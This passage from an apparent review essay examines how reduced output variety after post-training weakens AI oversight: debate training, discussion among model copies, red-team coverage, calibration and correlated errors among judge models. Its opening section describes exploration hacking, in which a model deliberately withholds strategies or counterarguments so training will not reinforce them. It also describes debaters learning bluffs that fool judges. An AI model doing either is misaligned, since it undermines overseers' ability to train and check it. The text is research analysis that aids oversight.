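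Buhl and colleagues are mainly concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. It might, for instance, withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. The case therefore needs exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the debaters are not missing large rewards from untried strategies. Nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees, which Buhl and colleagues call "a major gap". They also say they have no good evidence that training won't get stuck in a local minimum. Mode collapse could make debaters omit the same arguments unintentionally, so evidence that a model isn't scheming would not close the gap.

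Some of the proposed checks would catch ordinary collapse better than others. One is to hold the generator fixed and keep training the critic to see whether the generator's reward falls. But if the critic starts from its collapsed policy, it may miss the same objections, so starting from an earlier checkpoint or a different model would be better. Another is best-of-n sampling from a trusted model. If that model raises the missing objection 1% of the time, 100 samples have a 63% chance of including it.

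When the generator and critic learn at once, the win rate can stay level while their strategies keep changing, possibly in circles. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues played each version of the generator against slightly earlier and later versions of the critic. Both players seemed to stop improving by about 40% of the way through training, with no clear sign of cycling. But because these opponents came from nearby checkpoints, the test could miss a weakness to a tactic the critic had abandoned long before, which a league of older opponents could reveal.

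Buhl and colleagues note that more exploration helps much less if the reward is unreliable. With the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments, a critic that explored more widely might only have found better bluffs. In their sketch, Buhl and colleagues have in mind a newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, in which one player breaks an answer into smaller claims and the other assigns each a probability. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on this protocol and studied how its incentives can go wrong even with rewards designed to match the theory.

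### Discussion among copies

When copies of a model discuss a question without any training, some loss of variety is intended, because the copies are supposed to abandon wrong answers. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, measured how often the copies abandon right ones instead. Three copies of a model answered a multiple-choice question, discussed it for three rounds and then took a majority vote. The paper counted a change from a correct majority to a wrong one as a collapse, which is distinct from mode collapse, and the reverse as a correction.

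Final accuracy can hide how often discussion changes a panel's answers from right to wrong (collapses) or from wrong to right (corrections). One panel of GLM-4.6 models got 152 of 200 questions right before discussion and 151 after it, a net loss of one that came from six collapses and five corrections.

Across 6,925 discussions there were 253 collapses, and 59% of them began in the first round. Li and colleagues replayed 6,525 of the discussions, nearly all between copies of three small models, to test the effect of freezing the answers, which means keeping the original majority and ignoring the discussion. Freezing would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. It would be worthwhile only if a collapse were at least 3.2 times as harmful as a missed correction. On a separate set of 1,255 discussions with many collapses, a narrower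 rule based on whether the majority changed in the first round prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, obtained a less favourable result with ten copies of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They compared discussion with self-correction, in which each copy revises its answer without seeing the others' answers. Self-correction was at least as accurate in all six main comparisons, although the differences for Llama were small enough to be due to chance. They also varied how many peers' answers each copy could see. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5 on difficult multiple-choice questions after three rounds.

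| Peers seen | Accuracy | Agreement with the most common answer | Right answer given by at least one copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (self-correction) | 67 | 82 | 88 |
| 2 | 61 | 82 | 83 |
| 4 | 60 | 85 | 77 |
| 9 | 61 | 90 | 74 |

Before any revision, at least one copy had the right answer 75% of the time. Self-correction raised this to 88%, but two rounds of full discussion, in which each copy saw all its peers' responses, left it at 74%. On arithmetic problems, a higher temperature made the initial answers more varied, but this difference nearly disappeared after discussion. Agreement rose from 58% to 84% at the lower temperature and from 50% to 83% at the higher one.

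Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the convergence to conformity, and report that up to 85.5% of copies adopted their peers' most common answer. This rate appears to include copies that already held that answer, so it overstates the pressure to conform. Agreement was 90% with discussion and 82% with self-correction, and this difference is a better measure of that pressure.

Li and colleagues found the opposite in a follow-up, where private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than discussion when ties counted as wrong. When each tie was given the expected score of a random choice between the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points less accurate to 0.4 points more accurate. Much of the benefit of discussion in those tests therefore came from avoiding ties. That benefit would be smaller in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, which used ten copies and a rule for breaking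 ties. The models and prompts also differed, so this probably explains only part of the disagreement.

### Creative tasks

When there is no single right answer, convergence is harder to justify. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had groups of five copies of a model write stories, essays, research ideas and solutions to practical problems. The copies discussed their drafts for two rounds, and then the same model judged them and chose one. The researchers repeated this to see whether separate groups produced different results. The table shows averages across the four benchmarks. Variety is the Vendi score of five final outputs, so the maximum is 5.

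| Method | Quality, Qwen3 | Variety, Qwen3 | Quality, Gemma 3 | Variety, Gemma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One copy | 69.8 | 1.96 | 78.1 | 2.18 |
| Choosing among five drafts, no discussion | 71.2 | 1.96 | 79.3 | 2.16 |
| Discussion | 77.8 | 1.91 | 83.2 | 2.08 |
| Discussion with personas | 78.1 | 2.01 | 83.0 | 2.20 |
| Creative-MAD | 77.8 | 2.41 | 82.9 | 2.56 |

Discussion clearly improved quality, and it lowered variety by only 2% for Qwen and 5% for Gemma. Choosing a draft without discussion had almost no effect on variety, which suggests that variety fell because the copies influenced one another.

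Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that the final outputs of separate groups can stay varied only if the copies within each group also stay varied. This isn't true in general, because five groups could each agree completely on a different story. The argument holds only if the groups converge on similar outputs, which is plausible for copies of one model with the same prompt.

Creative-MAD changes debate in two ways. It gives each copy of the model a lasting thinking style, such as analytical, emotional or analogical, and repeats it in the prompt every round. It also shows each copy only the two drafts whose embeddings differ most from its own. Ordinary personas, such as professions, increased variety at the start, but variety then fell about as fast as it did without them.

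Both changes seem to help. On research ideas, Qwen's variety was 2.47 with ordinary discussion. With thinking styles, it was 2.75 when each copy saw the two most similar drafts, 2.88 with two random drafts and 3.04 with the two least similar. In a small study, people judged Creative-MAD's outputs more varied than those of ordinary discussion on 35 of 40 requests. Creative-MAD was also more varied than a single copy working without discussion, so some of the gain comes from the styles themselves and not just from reversing the loss of variety that discussion causes.

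### Comparing the remedies

Restricting what the copies see preserves variety, but the system also needs a way to use it. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, showing each copy two peers instead of nine kept the right answer in the group more often, but accuracy did not change because the majority still outvoted it. A judge that could recognise the right answer would benefit from this variety. In creative work, variety is valuable in itself, so the same kind of restriction helps directly.

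Another option is to mix different models, since their errors might differ. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested two mixed teams of ten on two benchmarks. In three of the four cases, the mixed team's discussion was 12 to 25 points less accurate than that of the better single-model team. In the fourth, a team of Llama and Ministral scored 62.0% on arithmetic, compared with 39.3% for the better of the two models when teamed with its own copies.

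These results come from single runs of 100 questions, and the worst of them looks unreliable. In the team of Qwen and Llama, at least one member had the right arithmetic answer only 19% of the time before any discussion, compared with 40% for Qwen alone and 45% for Llama alone. Mixing can't explain this drop, because the models had not yet seen one another's answers. The problems may have been harder, or the set-up may have been faulty. The experiment shows that mixing models does not reliably help, but it is weak evidence that mixing is harmful.

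Unlike these remedies, word limits block a particular exploit without adding variety. They also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error at length. Kenton and colleagues found that with a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, and the weakened judge still fell for short bluffs. Letting the generator reply helped more with that judge, raising accuracy almost to the level reached with the stronger judge in debates without a reply. The reply gave the judge a second account of the disputed point, though the generator also learned to use capital letters and accusations.

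Thinking styles would be easy to add to a trained critic's prompt, but the critic might stop following them during training. Kenton and colleagues' critic developed the same adversarial habits whether its prompt asked for honesty or for the strongest case against the solution. If reinforcement learning can override an instruction to be honest, it can probably override one to be analytical or imaginative, unless the reward also depends on following the instruction.

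## What loss of variety costs oversight

People who oversee a model learn about it largely by sampling its outputs. They test it, compare its answers and use other models to check them. These methods give less information when the samples or the checkers are too similar.

### Failures that tests miss

Suppose a model fails on a certain kind of prompt with probability p, and testers draw n independent answers. As with pass@k, the chance that they see at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

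If a failure occurs in 1% of responses, testers who draw 300 responses have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If post-training lowers the rate to 0.01%, their chance falls to 3%, and they would need about 30,000 draws for a 95% chance. Testers who see no failures in 300 draws can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 0.01%, a service that handles a million such prompts would still produce about 100 failures.

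Even that conclusion holds only for the conditions of the test. If a single token decides whether the answer fails, with odds of about 1 to 10,000 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 2 takes the square root of the odds, making them 1 to 100. In a test at a temperature of 0.5, the odds would be 1 to 100 million. Selection can also make a rare answer more common. If a reward model ranks the failing answer highest, best-of-1,000 sampling at a temperature of 1 returns it 9.5% of the time. A different prompt can shift the odds even further. In the Alice-and-Bob demonstration by Barzdukas and colleagues, a test on label-A questions alone would have shown only improvement.

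This is true of any rare failure, with or without mode collapse. Collapse adds to the problem by making many uncommon behaviours very rare under default conditions, even though they may not be rare under others.

The formula also assumes independent draws, but similar tests are not independent. Suppose 1% of attack families get past a model's safety training, and attacks in the same family all succeed or all fail. Then 300 prompts from 300 families have a 95% chance of including a successful attack, but 300 prompts from ten families have only a 9.6% chance. The extra prompts make the results for those ten families more certain but leave all the other families untested. If results within a family instead have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 prompts from ten families estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as 19 independent prompts. A red-teaming attacker that keeps using one kind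 of attack can therefore produce a long test log that gives little reassurance about the model's safety.

The arithmetic is certain, but it does not show how many real failures post-training has hidden from testers, so the size of the effect in practice is an inference. The closest measurement concerns ordinary answers. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into a single group. In a comparison on 200 of the questions, this happened for 28.5% of them with a post-trained Qwen3 model and 1.0% with its base model.

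These rates are rough because the grouping compares pairs of adjacent letters, so it can merge "It opened in 1912" with "It opened in 1921". The rates may also depend on answer length. On 50 questions, the rate fell from 32% with a limit of 40 tokens to 8% with a limit of 200, although Liu also reports 33.5% at 200 tokens on a larger set. Other post-trained models gave far more varied answers, with rates of 5.5% for a small Llama model, 1.0% for a Mistral model and 0.5% for Tulu 3. Ten samples may therefore reveal little more than one for some post-trained models, but much more for others.

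### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Self-consistency samples several solutions to a question and takes the most common final answer. The share of samples that agree can serve as a measure of confidence. Semantic entropy extends the idea to free text. A classifier groups answers that entail one another, and the score is the entropy of the groups' shares. If ten samples fall into groups of six, three and one, the semantic entropy is 0.90. If all ten agree, it is 0. Overseers can treat a high score as a warning that the model is guessing.

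This works only if agreement tracks correctness, and there is good reason to expect that in a base model. Suppose that on some recognisable class of questions, a base model gives its most likely answer 70% of the probability, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the model's prediction loss, so pretraining tends to lower it. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss. They argue that base models should be close to perfectly calibrated whenever they can predict, before they start writing, how their own answers will be distributed.

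A reward for correct answers instead pulls the model towards always giving its best guess. Suppose the model can't do better than a 60–40 guess between two answers. If it gives the likelier one 60% of the time, a single sample is right 52% of the time. Training can raise this to 60% by making the model always give the likelier answer. Its samples then all agree, which suggests certainty even though the answer has a 40% chance of being wrong. A KL penalty only weakens this effect. Starting from the same 60–40 split, the optimal policy gives the likelier answer 92% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.05.

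Nakkiran and colleagues tested the prediction in more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They drew 50 answers per question and compared how often the most common answer appeared with how often it was right. Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, while post-trained models were often overconfident. The base and SFT versions of one Mistral model were better calibrated than its DPO version. This fits the theory, because DPO, unlike SFT, doesn't train on prediction loss.

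*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) measures two kinds of confidence in three base models and their instruction-tuned versions, using three multiple-choice benchmarks. The first is the probability a model gives to each answer option, and the second is the model's stated estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration error here is the gap between average confidence and accuracy among answers of similar confidence, averaged over all answers. The table gives percentages on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, before and after instruction tuning.

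| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error, option probabilities | Calibration error, stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 → 71.7 | 4.4 → 21.3 | 40.8 → 29.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.6 → 59.7 | 1.2 → 22.3 | 36.6 → 35.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.1 → 68.4 | 0.5 → 5.9 | 16.6 → 23.7 |

Post-training made the option probabilities worse calibrated in all nine pairings of model and benchmark. It improved the calibration of stated confidence in six of them, though stated confidence was much worse calibrated to begin with.

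Proskurina and colleagues also sampled five explanations per answer. The explanations became more alike in all nine cases, but changes in their variety did not consistently match changes in calibration. So although variety and calibration both decline after post-training, a model whose wording has become less varied does not necessarily have less reliable confidence.

Overconfidence has other causes. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) traces part of it to how instruction-tuned models assess their own answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards guessing.

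Errors that a model repeats every time are the hardest to detect. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected wrong answers that stayed the same across 15 further samples. They scored each detection method by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on repeated ones. This drop follows almost by definition, because repeated answers have almost no entropy.

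Their more informative result is that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied across samples than smaller ones did, but about as many errors that repeated across samples. As models grow, a larger share of their errors are therefore ones that sampling cannot expose. All the models were post-trained, so the comparison does not show how many of the repeated errors post-training caused.

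Developers who keep the base model can recover part of the signal. In *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the post-trained model writes the answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model assigns to the answer's tokens. With Llama 3.1 on trivia questions, this gave a calibration error of 3.1%, compared with 17.3% for the post-trained model's own probabilities and 24.4% for semantic entropy. On Natural Questions, another factual question set, the error was still 24.6%, about half that of either alternative. More supervised fine-tuning may also help. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that it restored calibrated confidence in a small Qwen3 model whose previous training had ended with reinforcement learning.

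### Overseers that share errors

A second model can catch errors that a model's own samples do not reveal, provided that it goes wrong on different cases. Simple agreement is a poor test of this, because two accurate models will agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would show:

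κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each answer 70% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 49% of questions and both will choose the same wrong option on 3%, so we would expect them to agree on 52%. If they actually agree on 76%, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. The full measure, CAPA, uses the models' probabilities for each option instead of only their top choices.

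Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without access to an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between similarity and marks was 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

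A strong model trained on a weaker one's labels also improved less when the two models were more alike. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models.

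Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a simpler method in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They compared pairs of models only on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On another with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more, even after the researchers accounted for developer and architecture.

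Random choice is a lenient baseline, because both people and models pick some wrong options more often than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the figures, especially for accurate models, since two models that both gave the true answer would count as sharing an error. Even so, a judge that shares a model's errors will accept them, whatever caused them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, particularly those from the same developer.

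The result from *Too Consistent to Detect* looks more hopeful. Among questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model always made the same error, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated that error on only 9.6%. This is compatible with the 60% figure, which covers only questions that both models got wrong, whereas the 9.6% also counts questions that the larger model got right. A different, stronger model can catch many errors, but when it is also wrong, it often makes the same mistake.

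These studies measured correlated errors, but not how much of the correlation comes from post-training. *Artificial Hivemind* found that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. This is consistent with post-training narrowing their answers in similar ways, but common pretraining data could also explain it. A direct test would compare error correlations among several developers' base models with those among the post-trained versions of the same models.

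### How many judges a jury is worth

Suppose that K judges each make an error with probability e, and that any two judges' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the share of judges that are wrong is

e(1 − e)[1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

If the judges' errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the variance is divided by K. If the errors are positively correlated, K judges reduce the variance only as much as K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ] independent judges would. Five judges with ρ = 0.6 are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the equivalent number above 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

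The effect on a majority vote depends on how the correlation arises. Suppose each of the five judges is wrong 20% of the time, and that they share a single verdict in 60% of cases and decide independently in the rest, so ρ is 0.6. The majority is then wrong 14% of the time, compared with 6% for five independent judges. All five are wrong together in 12% of cases instead of 0.03%, so an overseer who accepts anything the jury approves unanimously would be badly misled.

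Measured correlations are lower than 0.6, but they still make a panel worth far fewer independent judges than it contains. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten judges are worth 3.51 independent ones. It also reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two Qwen judges trained in the same way with different random seeds, and an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore reduces the correlation but leaves much of it.

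In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested whether juries beat their best member. They had 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters mark solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems, with the correct answer available. They formed all ten possible three-judge juries from the top five judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference well within sampling error. If the three members of that jury had made independent errors, a majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from mistakes by the program that decided which verdicts were right, which no jury can correct.

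A checker with a different design may not help much either. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three language model judges with Jev, a model that returns only a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They picked 84 cases in which Jev was confident and wrong. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 96% of their verdicts on these cases, whereas independent errors would have given about 50%. With a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 87% and 48%.

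On the tests with several human raters, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of a vague scale. Even so, a typical jury was not significantly more accurate than its best judge. Using Jev for the cases it was confident about and one of the three language models for the rest saved money, but it raised accuracy over the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

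### Diverse panels in debate

Diversity made a clearer difference when judges could discuss a case. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological claims before panels of three or seven weaker models. About half of the judges were instructed to start from a true belief about the topic and the rest from a false one. Uniform panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels drew on five models from three developers. The judges read the debate, discussed it among themselves and gave a final verdict.

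Discussion raised the accuracy of the diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while accuracy in the uniform panels fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. That drop could be chance, but the 8.9-point difference between the effects of discussion on the two kinds of panel was statistically significant. With three judges, the difference was smaller and not significant. Increasing the panel from three to seven judges did not significantly improve final accuracy in either kind of panel.

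This may be because discussion among copies mainly pulled judges towards the majority, whether or not the majority was right. In uniform seven-judge panels, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In diverse panels, they abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of independent errors. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in diverse panels different demographic personas, and the mix of models was more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4 before the debate began. Comparing gains instead of final scores only partly solves this problem, because better models may also gain more from discussion. Uniform panels of each of the five models, with the same set of personas, would be a fairer control.

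### When low variety is an advantage

If training lowers a failure rate from 1% to 0.01%, testers will probably miss the failure, but a million uses will produce about 100 failures instead of 10,000. Safety training is meant to achieve this reduction. The harm comes from treating a clean test as proof that the failure is gone, or from training that also removes acceptable behaviour.

A narrow policy is also easier to test within the conditions that testers choose. A model that fails 1% of the time on every prompt has the same overall failure rate as one that always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Once testers find a failure in the second model, they can reproduce it at will and check whether a fix works. In the first model, they would need 100 attempts on average to see the failure again. They can also test the second model just once per prompt, which leaves time to test a wider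 range of prompts. Unusual outputs should stand out more when a model's usual outputs vary less, which could help monitoring, but this is an inference that none of the experiments here tested.

Narrowing can even improve calibration. When Nakkiran and colleagues let base models reason step by step on grade-school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often led the others by only a small margin. The models were underconfident, so training that concentrated probability on the leading answer would have made agreement among sampled answers a more accurate guide to whether that answer was right.

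Agreement between overseers is not a fault when they are right. Two perfect judges would always agree, and replacing one with a less accurate model would add variety but make the pair worse. Accuracy can matter more than independence even when judges make many mistakes. Five independent judges that are each wrong 30% of the time reach a wrong majority verdict in 16% of cases, so a single judge with a 10% error rate is more accurate than their majority vote. Developers who want a more varied jury should therefore look for judges that are right where the current ones are wrong, which requires a set of cases with trustworthy answers.
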